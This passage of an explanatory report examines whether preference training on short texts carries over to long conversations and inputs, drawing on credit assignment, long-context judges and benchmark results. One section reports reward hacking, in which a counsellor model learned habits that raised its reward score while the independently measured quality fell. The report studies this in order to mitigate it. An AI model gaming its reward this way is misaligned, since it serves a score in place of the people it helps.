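Later work adapted other training methods to conversations. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) covers multi-turn versions of DPO and of KTO, a related method that learns from unpaired replies marked good or bad. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses the model's skill with single prompts as a guide. Its method merges everything the user has said into one message, then rewards replies in the conversation that the original model would be likely to write in response to that message. A second reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

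### Which reply deserves the credit?

If a conversation with 40 replies ends badly, a single final score does not show which reply caused the failure. Working that out is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts early RLHF, where replies were about 500 tokens long, with tasks in which a model acts over 10 to 100 turns or more. One set of software tasks averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The simplest methods apply the final result equally to every token, so a wrong step at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

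If a conversation of 40 replies gets a single final score, and each reply shifts that score by an independent random amount of similar size, the score's variance is about 40 times the variance from one reply. Detecting the effect of one reply then takes about 40 times as many conversations as it would if that reply had its own score.

Collecting more logs does not always solve the problem. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from a record of the text, actions and outcomes whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an assistant asks questions only of patient users and gives impatient users a direct answer. The logs don't record patience, and every conversation ends well. The logs would look the same whether questions suit everyone and a direct answer would have failed with the patient users, or direct answers suit everyone and a question would have annoyed the impatient ones.

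With simulated users, a trainer can test how a reply affects later turns by returning to the same point in the conversation, trying different replies and comparing the results. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way to give emotional support, restoring the simulated user's state before each candidate reply. The trained model scored 75.4 for improving the user's state when the reward covered one turn ahead, and 79.1 when it covered two. Covering three turns was worse than covering two because the later turns added noise.

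Wu and colleagues also settled on two turns, as a compromise between benefit and resources used. A reward that covers only two turns would not credit a question about allergies in message 4 for a safe recipe in message 80. Another option is to give separate feedback along the way. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method in which early turns receive credit for their own quality, such as how useful a search was, plus a share of the final result.

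Training with simulated users works only if they behave like real ones. Zhu and colleagues, who build simulators for a mental health chatbot, found that general-purpose models playing the user fail to reproduce the negative and resistant behaviour of real users. A chatbot that does well in simulation can therefore still do badly with real users.

### How short is the data?

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) report in *TurnWise* that open training recipes consist mainly of single-turn data. They also found that adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations narrowed the gap between OLMo 3's performance in conversation and on single prompts. The added conversations had two to eight user messages, whereas the peanut conversation has about 40.

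Some developers train on more than single replies. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes RLHF on a mixture of dialogues and single prompts, with explicit scores for coherence across turns and for staying faithful to what the user said earlier. Such scores could directly penalise the peanut recipe. Developers of leading closed models rarely publish the make-up of their data, so it is hard to know how far they rely on single replies.

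Training on multi-turn examples does not guarantee better results on multi-turn tasks. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compares two datasets of about 700 examples each for teaching a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to use tools. On a multi-turn test, the model scored 15.9 after training on multi-turn examples and 20.2 after training on single-turn ones. The suggested explanation is that the quality of the examples and their similarity to the test matter more than the number of turns. These figures come from a single training run, and the task was tool use, not general conversation.

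### Can judges cope with long text?

Long interactions are hard for human raters to cover because they take so long to read. The peanut conversation's 24,000 tokens are about 18,000 words, which take 75 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. An input of 128,000 tokens would take more than six hours.

Many reward models also judge long contexts badly. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Long-RewardBench, which gives a judge a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more answers to compare. Its tasks include answering questions about documents, summarising, citing sources and coding. They mainly tested generative reward models, which write a verdict and an explanation instead of producing only a number. In an initial test of four such judges on two tasks, the best almost always chose correctly when the context was under 1,000 tokens. By 4,000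 tokens, the accuracy of all four had fallen below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

Results vary more on a wider mix of tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices between two answers at three context lengths, and the average on RewardBench, a standard test with short texts.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J (7 billion weights) | 65.4 | 16.8 | 0.8 | 84.4 |
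| Con-J after LongRM training | 65.4 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 8B after LongRM training | 60.3 | 53.3 | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4 | 64.2 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 56.5 | 80.9 | 88.1 |

Poor judgement alone can't explain a score near zero on a two-way choice, since random guessing would get about half the answers right. In many of these failures, the judge didn't follow the required format and gave no usable verdict. In others, its verdict contradicted its own explanation. Not every judge gets worse with length, as the rows for Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro show. The "correct" choices came from automatic measures, such as word overlap with a reference answer, rather than from human preferences.

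Reward models that output only a number, the kind used in standard RLHF, did better. Tang and colleagues tested two and found that both were already accurate and that further training could add only about two points. Their results support the premise for many judges that write out verdicts, but not for reward models in general.

To remedy this, they first find the passages that matter for a question and have a strong model evaluate the answers from those passages alone. They then put the rest of the text back, so the example is long but its label comes from a short text. They fine-tune the judge on these examples, mixed with ordinary short ones, which teaches it to check answers against the context.

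In the second stage, several existing reward models score each answer separately, and a vote determines the verdict. A variant of DPO then trains the judge to prefer explanations that fit the verdict over ones that contradict it. Both stages together take at most 36 hours on eight GPUs. Extending a judge's context window alone had improved its results on long texts but worsened them on short ones. The new method mostly avoided that decline, although Qwen3 8B still lost about three points on short texts.

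The trained judges are still far from reliable. The best averaged 43.9% on the full benchmark, which includes ranking up to four answers, compared with 37.5% for random choice. Even so, Tang and colleagues were able to use the new judge to train another model. They had the model write two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts and fine-tuned it on whichever answer the judge preferred. The model's scores on a test of long documents improved, whereas a judge trained only on short texts gave no effective guidance.

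### A longer episode with the same reward model

Training over several turns does not remove a reward model's flaws. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, in which a language model rates ten-turn conversations with simulated patients on a scale of 1 to 6.

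During training on single replies, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. This is over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking. The reward encouraged habits such as beginning with "Okay", which the model did in almost none of its replies at first and in about 60% by the end.

Baldo and colleagues also tried multi-turn training. They had the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, scored each one based on the conversation so far, and used the average as the reward. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, even though the reward model could now mark down a reply for beginning with "Okay" when several earlier ones had. The counsellor also developed some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once.

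Changing the reward during training worked better. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 sampled replies with their scores and looked for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge checked every new reply for the habits found so far, and the reward became

r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in y)

With the penalties, the score of a reply that earns 1.2 but shows three listed habits falls to −0.3, below a plain reply that scores 0.8. Habits that stopped appearing dropped off the list. In single-reply training, the penalties raised the final MindEval score from 3.37 to 3.80. In multi-turn training, a conversation lost points once for each habit it contained, and MindEval scores stayed high.

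Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs that targeted the known habits. The counsellor then exploited mostly different habits. However, their multi-turn reward still averaged scores for single replies, and no episode had more than four replies. It remains open whether preferences between whole conversations would be as easy to exploit.

### What would count as a limit?

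The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the training prompts, so if those prompts are short, neither measures what the model does with 24,000 tokens of conversation. But training changes weights that the model uses for inputs of every length, so it also changes the model's behaviour on long inputs. The conclusion therefore would not follow directly even if every premise were true. The main reply to the argument is that models generalise, so training on short exchanges may be enough.

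A "limit" of preference training could mean that the training damages a long-range ability, fails to supply one, or could not supply one. Evidence of damage would be a model that does worse on long inputs after preference training than before it, and worse than a copy given the same amount of further training without preferences. InstructGPT scored lower on SQuAD and DROP after preference training, which meets the first condition, but only for short passages.

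If training on single replies merely fails to teach a model to handle long interactions, its performance on long inputs should stay roughly the same after that training and improve when developers use longer data, a better judge or a score for the whole conversation. Lang, Graf, Tang and their colleagues report gains that fit this pattern, although mostly for conversations of a few turns or for models that judge text.

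Showing that preference training cannot supply an ability requires an argument about what information the model receives. Failed experiments are not enough, because a better dataset might succeed. Suppose two users open new sessions with the same request for dinner ideas, and only one has a peanut allergy. If the weights and the text in the context window are identical, each possible reply has the same probability for both users. Training could make the model avoid peanuts for everyone, or always ask about allergies, but it could not make the model treat these two users differently.

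## How reliably do current models use very long inputs?

Preference training can have caused a weakness in using long inputs, or failed to fix one, only if models have that weakness. How weak they appear depends on the test. By 2024, many models could find one out-of-place sentence in a long document almost every time. In the first half of 2026, leading models still often made mistakes when picking the right one of eight similar passages or following links scattered over a million tokens. Anthropic has since switched to a different kind of test in its reports on newer models, which makes their handling of long text harder to judge.

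### Four tests in miniature

The simplest test is called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence, such as "The best noodle shop in Leeds is on Vicar Lane", in a long text made up of unrelated essays and asks the model for the best noodle shop in Leeds. The tester repeats this with the sentence at different depths and with texts of different lengths. The sentence is easy to find because it is unrelated to the essays, shares most of its words with the question, and is the only part of the text that looks like an answer.

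RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2024, has 13 tasks, most of them harder than the simple needle test. One scatters lines such as "X1 = 4071", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" through other text and asks for every variable equal to 4071. A model that finds only the first line misses two of the three. Another task asks for the most common words in a long list, so no single passage contains the answer. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models that advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens. The models did almost perfectly on the needle test, but only about half met the paper's standard at 32,000 tokens. That standard was the score of a small Llama 2 model at 4,000 tokens.

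Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) uses a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, with other requests in between. Suppose the user asks for a noodle recipe eight times and gets a different one each time. The last message asks the model to repeat the second recipe word for word. Software measures how closely each reply matches the correct text, and the score is the average. A wrong recipe can earn partial credit because it shares some wording with the right one, so a score of 78 doesn't mean that 78% of the replies were right. A model that picked one of the eight recipes at random would choose correctly 12.5% of the time.

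GraphWalks fills the window with a list of one-way links between nodes that have meaningless names. A tiny version would be a→b, a→c, b→d, c→d, c→e, e→f. One task, a breadth-first search (BFS), asks which nodes are exactly two steps from a, and the answer is d and e. The other asks for the parents of d, the nodes that link to it, which are b and c. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's listed nodes that are correct and R is the share of the correct nodes that it listed. If the model answers only "d" to the first question, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

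A high score on the needle test is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the other three tests. If a model finds any single fact 99% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all of 50 facts only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). GraphWalks also requires the model to use the result of one lookup to choose the next, and in MRCR a model can find all eight recipes but miscount them.

These tests all tell the model what to look for, but in the peanut allergy example, the request for a noodle recipe in message 80 doesn't mention allergies. The model has to recognise for itself that message 3 matters.

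### Position, length and distraction

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), the best-known early study, gave models a question and a set of short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. With 20 documents, about 4,000 tokens in total, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76% of questions correctly when the right document came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. It scored 56% without any documents, so providing them did not help when the answer was in the middle. The study tested 2023 models, and 4,000 tokens is now a short prompt.

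In July 2025 Hong, Troynikov and Huber published *Context Rot*, a study of 18 then-current models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They worked at Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, which searches a store of documents and puts only the relevant passages in a model's context window. Chroma therefore benefits if people believe that long inputs make models worse.

The study's main strength is that Hong and colleagues kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. Longer documents usually bring harder questions, so a drop in scores could otherwise come from either. They also checked that the haystack contained no other answer, and used software to measure how close each needle was in meaning to its question. At short lengths, the models did well even when needle and question had little in common. Scores on those pairs fell most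 as the haystack grew, which means that the length caused the drop, not the question itself. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*.

The researchers then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that did not answer the question. A single distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. Claude models tended to decline to answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. The models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they left the essays intact, and they have no firm explanation for this.

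In another experiment, closer to the allergy case, the models answered questions about a user's past chats, once with about 113,000 tokens of chat history and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. They did much better with the short version. This comparison overstates how well retrieval software would do, because the researchers had already picked out the right passages. A real search for "noodle recipe" might miss the message about peanuts.

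In another test, the models had to copy a long string of one repeated word that contained a single different word. Accuracy also fell with length, but the required output grew with the input, so this result is weaker evidence about reading. There is good evidence that length alone hurt the performance of mid-2025 models, and Chroma released its code so that others could check the results. But developers have since replaced all 18 models, some several times.

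### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a long report on the model's capabilities and safety, includes results on MRCR with eight similar items. Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 78.3 on inputs of roughly 524,000 to a million. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.4 and 24.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, scored 10.8 and 18.5, about what random picking would achieve.

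Scores also depend on who runs the test. On the shorter inputs, GPT-5.2 scored 63.9 in an outside evaluation and 70.0 in OpenAI's own. A gap of a few points between two companies' models may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability.

A benchmark's name can also overstate the length of its inputs. In the February card, Opus 4.6 scored 38.7 at maximum effort on "GraphWalks BFS 1M", but half of the problems in that set were only 256,000 tokens long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reported the two halves separately. Opus 4.6 had scored 61.1 on the shorter problems and 16.3 on the longer ones. Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 on the longer ones.

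OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 on the same task, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic had changed the test to fix two faults. It gives full marks when a model correctly answers that no node qualifies, whereas the published scoring gives zero. It also reworded the BFS question to ask explicitly for only the nodes at the stated distance, because some models had included nodes on the way there. Anthropic ran the longest problems on an internal set-up because they exceed the one-million-token limit for customers.

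Developers have since replaced all the models these figures describe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, report neither MRCR nor GraphWalks. The only test in either card under "long context" is ProgramBench, which gives the model a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and about 247,000 hidden checks determine the score. In September, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the checks, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%.

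Anthropic considers ProgramBench a strong measure of long-context coding because its tasks can fill the whole million-token window and resemble customers' work. Rebuilding SQLite is indeed closer to real work than finding the parents of a random node. But a model can fail because it lacks programming skill, or succeed by reopening a file after losing track of its contents. The pass rate also combines short and long episodes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses as its window fills.

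In the July card, Opus 5 also passed 83% of the checks after one episode and 93% after five. Each new episode started with an empty window and the code left by the previous one. The ten-point gain came from more working time and the saved files, which served as an external store. In a web-search test in the same card, Anthropic allowed Opus 5 up to ten million tokens but had it compact its context at 200,000, a fifth of its window. Anthropic may have chosen that limit as much for cost as for reliability.

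The product pages for the latest models add little. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* advertises a million-token window, which describes capacity rather than reliability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on coding, web search, computer use and other work, but not on finding or combining facts in a long input. None of these results shows how the three models would score on MRCR or GraphWalks at a million tokens. The fast progress on GraphWalks suggests that they would beat May's models, but this is less certain because a newer model did far worse on MRCR than the one it replaced.

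### The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 came out between the February and May cards. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, an article summarising Anthropic's report on that model, gives its score on eight-item MRCR at a million tokens as 32.2, down from 78.3 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's own card confirms the Opus 4.6 score. A second review, *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, also reports a decline at a million tokens and gives the same score as the article for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The exact figure of 32.2 depends on the article, but there is little doubt that the score fell a long way.

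The table lists these scores alongside the GraphWalks results from the May card. The MRCR scores for Opus 4.6 come from the runs that allowed 64,000 tokens for reasoning.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight items, up to 256,000 tokens | 91.9 | 59.2 | not reported |
| MRCR, eight items, up to a million tokens | 78.3 | 32.2 | not reported |
| GraphWalks BFS, 256,000 tokens | 61.1 | 76.9 | 85.9 |
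| GraphWalks BFS, a million tokens | 16.3 | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks parents, 256,000 tokens | 95.4 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| GraphWalks parents, a million tokens | 48.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, publicly explained that the company had been phasing MRCR out and had kept it in the Opus 4.7 card "for scientific honesty". Cherny objected that the test piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and said that Anthropic cares more about applied work than about retrieving hidden items from long text. Cherny called GraphWalks a better guide and said that the model did very well on long-context code in internal use.

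The table partly supports this. Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor on three of the four GraphWalks measures, so it had not become worse at long inputs in general. The company had also left MRCR out of its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the decision look less like a reaction to one poor score.

Still, the dismissal of MRCR goes too far. MRCR tests whether a model can handle an ordinary request, such as when a user who has received several noodle recipes types "go back to the second one." Cherny also said that the cards for future models would include GraphWalks, but by July it was gone from the card for Opus 5. The tests change so often that nobody outside the company can track one ability from model to model.

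*Opus 4.7 Part 2* suggests that Opus 4.6 scored high because it had a very large budget for reasoning before it answered. This is plausible, since a model with room to write can list all eight recipes in order and count them. Anthropic's two published scores for Opus 4.6, 78.3 with the 64,000-token allowance and 76.0 at maximum effort, don't settle the matter because both settings permit a great deal of reasoning.

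Opus 4.7 also came with a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. According to Anthropic's release page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same text can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A prompt that took 256,000 tokens before could now take about 346,000, so Opus 4.7's inputs may have been longer in the same test. The extra length is unlikely to explain most of the drop. Opus 4.6 scored 91.9 on the shorter inputs and 78.3 on inputs several times longer, while Opus 4.7 scored 59.2 on the shorter ones.

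The evidence doesn't establish that post-training caused the decline, although companies adjust it with every release. Developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining, so Opus 4.7's new tokenizer suggests that the two models differ in more than their post-training. The way the model reasons before answering also changed. To show that preference training caused the decline, Anthropic would have to test Opus 4.7 on MRCR just before and just after that stage.

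Preference training is compatible with good retrieval over very long inputs, at least when the model can reason at length. Anthropic lists RLHF among the methods it used on Opus 4.6, which scored 78.3 at a million tokens. The fall also shows that a developer can lose this ability from one release to the next while other abilities improve. On the release page for Opus 4.7, Anthropic describes the model as better than its predecessor at keeping and using notes in files across sessions, which is persistent memory, not long-context coherence.

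### Why a score cannot assign blame

A benchmark score for a finished model depends on the model's architecture, pretraining and post-training, as well as the test settings, and these factors interact.

Attention shows how. It is the mechanism by which a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, draws on earlier tokens. For each new token, the network gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that one token out of n is relevant and scores s points higher than all the others, which score the same. Its weight is then

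e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With s at 10, the relevant token gets 48% of the weight in the 24,000-token peanut conversation but only 2% in a million-token input. If eight passages look equally relevant, as in MRCR, each gets 11% even in the shorter text. Real models can do much better than this sketch because they have many layers and many sets of weights, but the sketch shows why longer inputs and similar passages both make the task harder.

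This could be a fault of the architecture, but it could equally be a failure of training to teach the network to separate relevant from irrelevant text sharply enough. If training raised s from 10 to 13.73, the relevant token would again get 48% of the weight at a million tokens. Pretraining could teach this, but most web documents are short, and developers usually add only a limited stage of training on long texts near the end. Post-training could also teach it, or could weaken what the network learned in pretraining, and most post-training examples are short too. A poor score at a million tokens is consistent with all of these explanations.

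Comparing two companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning, because the models differ in many other ways. The training descriptions in system cards don't show the effect either. The Opus 4.6 card lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback but doesn't give the length of the training examples. The cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 give only the aim of post-training, which is to produce an assistant that acts on the values in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

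A few open models can be compared before and after instruction tuning. *Lost in the Middle* tested one of them, MPT-30B, and found that both versions were less accurate when the relevant document was in the middle of the input, so instruction tuning did not create the dip.

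## Does preference training on short texts carry over to long ones?

Preference training on short texts partly carries over to long ones. It has made models' answers about long documents more helpful, at least when earlier training had already taught the models to read long documents. It has helped less, and less consistently, with finding evidence scattered through a long text and reasoning from it. Developers have made larger gains on those tasks by training directly on long documents.

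### Short pairs, better answers about long documents

The best evidence for transfer comes from Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes three models that accept up to a million tokens. Two are open, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Alibaba offers the third, Qwen2.5-Turbo, only as an online service. In the final training stage, the team applied a method similar to DPO to pairs of at most 8,192 tokens, reused from the training of its ordinary Qwen2.5 models.

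The team scored each model before and after this stage on LongBench-Chat, a set of 50 realistic requests about texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. A language model marks each answer from 1 to 10.

| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

All three models improved on texts longer than any in the preference data. The 14-billion-parameter model gained an average of 0.2 points per answer, or 10 points over 50 answers, so a few answers could account for its gain. The other two models gained more than three times as much.

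However, these models had already trained extensively on long texts. During pretraining, the texts were lengthened in stages from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. As the length increased from 32,768 tokens to the maximum, the 14-billion-parameter model's RULER score on 128,000-token inputs rose from 37.6 to 87.6. Instruction tuning then included examples of up to 262,144 tokens. Before training on the short preference pairs, the models could already read long documents and answer questions about them. Yang and colleagues also didn't test long preference pairs, or the same amount of extra training without preferences, so their result shows that short pairs help but not that they are enough.

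The last stretch, from 262,144 tokens to a million, needed no training. A text longer than any in training has some tokens that are further apart than any the model was trained on, which disrupts attention. Alibaba's software renumbers these distances to keep them within the range used in training. With this change, ordinary Qwen2.5 models trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens retrieved a hidden number from a million-token text more than 80% of the time. Some failures on long texts may therefore come from unfamiliar distances between tokens, which preference data would not fix.

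An older study from Meta also found that a model tuned on short texts could still handle long ones. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on short examples from the dataset behind Llama 2 Chat's RLHF, but with supervised training. The new model scored 71.4 on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, while Llama 2 Chat scored 56.7. Llama 2 Chat lacked the long pretraining, though, which probably explains much of the gap.

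Tuning on short texts had produced a usable long-context model, but Xiong and colleagues got even better results when they added long examples written by Llama 2 Chat. The QuALITY score rose to 77.3, and the score for questions about research papers rose from 22.3 to 38.9.

### How much of the gain is style?

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024) introduced LongBench-Chat in *LongAlign* and used it to measure how much long examples help in instruction tuning. They extended the context window of a 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 model to 64,000 tokens, then tuned the model on ordinary chats mixed with different numbers of long examples. It scored 3.73 with no long examples, 5.97 with 5,000 and 6.21 with 10,000. Its score on a test of short conversations hardly changed.

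The researchers also batched the training data differently for the model trained without long examples. That can't explain the gap, because changing the batching on the full dataset moved the score by at most 0.8 points.

These results are compatible with Alibaba's, because Bai and colleagues varied the instruction-tuning data, while Yang and colleagues added short preference pairs after instruction tuning had covered long documents. It seems likely that long examples teach a model to carry out tasks on long documents, and that short preference pairs then improve its answers. Bai and colleagues also found that scores for short and long requests rose at similar rates during training, which suggests that the two skills overlap.

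LongBench-Chat scores don't show whether better answers come from better reading of the document. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, GPT-4 judges each answer using the request, a human-written reference answer and some example marks, but it isn't given the document. Its marks agree with people's about as well as people's agree with each other, but it may miss an invented detail that the reference answer doesn't mention, and it may reward an answer for being clearer or more complete. The gains in Alibaba's table are therefore good evidence that answers became more helpful, but weaker evidence that retrieval improved.

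### LongPO: learning from the answer to a shorter text

A model often answers a question well when given one relevant passage but badly when given the whole document. *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to create preference data without human raters.

LongPO starts with a long document, say 100,000 tokens, and takes a passage of up to 32,000 tokens from it. The model writes an instruction based on the passage, then responds to it twice, once with only the passage and once with the whole document. LongPO labels the response from the passage as preferred and the response from the whole document as rejected. It then trains the model to favor the preferred response when given the whole document.

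LongPO also changes what DPO compares the model with. Ordinary DPO scores an answer y to a long input as

β log [π(y | x_long) / π_ref(y | x_long)]

where π_ref is the frozen starting model, called π₀ in the earlier formulas. This ties the new model to the old one's handling of long documents, which is exactly what needs to change. LongPO replaces the bottom term:

β log [π(y | x_long) / π_ref(y | x_short)]

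LongPO compares the model's behaviour when it reads the whole document with the starting model's behaviour when it reads only the relevant passage. Suppose the starting model is 50 times less likely to write the winning answer from the whole document than from the passage, and four times more likely to write the losing one. With β at 0.1, the winner scores −0.39 and the loser 0.14, so the loss starts at 0.99. Ordinary DPO's loss would start at 0.69 regardless of this gap. LongPO's loss falls to 0.69 if the model learns to give both answers the same probabilities from the whole document as the starting model gave them from the passage.

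Chen and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has a 32,000-token context window, and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows results after training on documents of up to 128,000 tokens. ∞Bench covers summarization and question answering on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

| Model and training | ∞Bench | RULER | LongBench-Chat (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, start | 13.8 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
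| Supervised, on winning answers | 30.0 | 73.2 | 4.25 |
| DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 | 4.08 |
| LongPO | 39.3 | 86.1 | 5.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, start | 27.1 | 72.2 | 5.80 |
| LongPO | 40.5 | 81.6 | 5.75 |

LongPO also preserved Mistral's scores on short tasks, while DPO and supervised training cut most of them by 10 to 20 points. Repeating LongPO with longer documents, up to 512,000 tokens, raised Mistral's ∞Bench score to 41.2.

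Mistral's low starting score on ∞Bench partly reflects its short window, so its gain includes learning to read texts of that length at all. The Qwen result is more informative. LongPO raised Qwen's ∞Bench score by 13 points but did not improve its LongBench-Chat score. If both tests depended on a single "long-context ability", one would expect both scores to rise.

The DPO baseline used the same long documents as LongPO, so LongPO's results don't show that training on short pairs fails. Part of LongPO's gain also comes from training the model to predict the text of the long documents and winning answers. When Chen and colleagues removed this part of the objective, long-context performance fell. The full objective multiplies the preference loss by only 0.01.

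The method also assumes that the passage contains everything the answer needs. In the peanut conversation, the passage might be messages 60 to 79 and the instruction "Suggest a noodle recipe". LongPO would train the model to favor a satay recipe written from those messages over a safe one written from the whole conversation.

### SoLoPO and a direct test of short training

*SoLoPO* (2025) splits preference training for long texts into two parts. One part trains the model to choose the better answer when it has only a short text, and the other trains it to score that answer the same way when the text is long:

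L = (preference loss on x_short) + α · |r(x_short, A) − r(x_long, A)|

A is the winning answer, r is the model's implicit score for A, and α sets the weight of the second part. With DPO, the gap between the scores is β · |log π(A | x_short) − log π(A | x_long)|. If the model is 50 times less likely to write A from the long text and β is 0.1, the gap is 0.39, and training pushes it toward zero.

The split has a mathematical justification. If irrelevant text makes the better answer harder to recognise, the preference loss on long texts has an upper bound made up of a loss on short texts and a term that grows with the gap in scores. Reducing both lowers this bound. For a task such as translation, where the whole text is relevant, the short and long texts are the same and the method becomes ordinary preference training.

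The experiments used 5,000 questions that need facts from several documents. The short texts averaged 1,100 tokens, and the long ones, which included more unrelated documents, averaged 7,500. The model wrote 32 responses to each short version. Software then picked a preferred and a rejected response by checking for the correct answer, so the preferences reflected correctness rather than style.

The researchers also used DPO to train separate models on only the short texts or only the long ones. This is the most direct test here of whether training on short texts carries over to long ones. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The RULER scores cover only that benchmark's question-answering tasks.

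| Training | LongBench v1 questions | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 16,000 | RULER, 32,000 | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 53.9 | 37.6 | 34.6 | 29.3 |
| Supervised, short texts | 38.6 | 63.8 | 42.3 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| DPO, short texts | 43.2 | 70.9 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 25.5 |
| DPO, long texts | 46.9 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 53.2 | 29.7 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 66.4 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 35.2 |

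On LongBench v1, which draws its questions from real documents, DPO on short texts achieved 70% of the gain from DPO on long ones. On RULER, it achieved practically all of the gain at 4,000 tokens, a third at 16,000, and two thirds at 32,000. The benefit was uneven across lengths, but it clearly carried over to texts almost 30 times as long as the training texts. Short-text DPO also beat supervised training on the same texts, so the preferences themselves helped.

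LongBench v2 gives the opposite result. It has 503 multiple-choice questions on varied tasks, including codebases and long dialogues, and guessing would score about 25. DPO on short texts lowered the model's score from 29.3 to 25.5, while supervised training on the same texts raised it to 30.8. This is evidence that the preference training itself caused the drop, rather than further training on the same texts.

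The damage doesn't look specific to long texts, however. The score dropped by 7.2 points on questions with under 32,000 tokens of text, but by only 1.1 points on those with 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. A more likely cause is that training on 5,000 questions of one type made the model worse at other types. SimPO, a related preference method, also lowered the score when applied to the short texts, but ORPO, another such method, left it unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly after ORPO on short texts.

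*SoLoPO*'s own method barely beat DPO trained on long texts on LongBench v1, but it scored 5.5 points higher on LongBench v2. It also cut DPO's training time by about half when the long texts were 9,000 tokens. With ORPO, it raised Llama's average on the RULER questions from 46.5 to 61.3, compared with 58.9 for ordinary ORPO trained on long texts.

*SoLoPO* also tested the Qwen model that LongPO's developers had released. It scored 32.9 on the LongBench v1 questions, slightly below the original Qwen model, even though it had gained 13 points on ∞Bench. LongPO's developers had trained it on documents of more than 64,000 tokens, while these questions involved at most 32,000. When retrained with LongPO on *SoLoPO*'s shorter data, the model scored 43.7, so the training data seems to matter at least as much as the formula.

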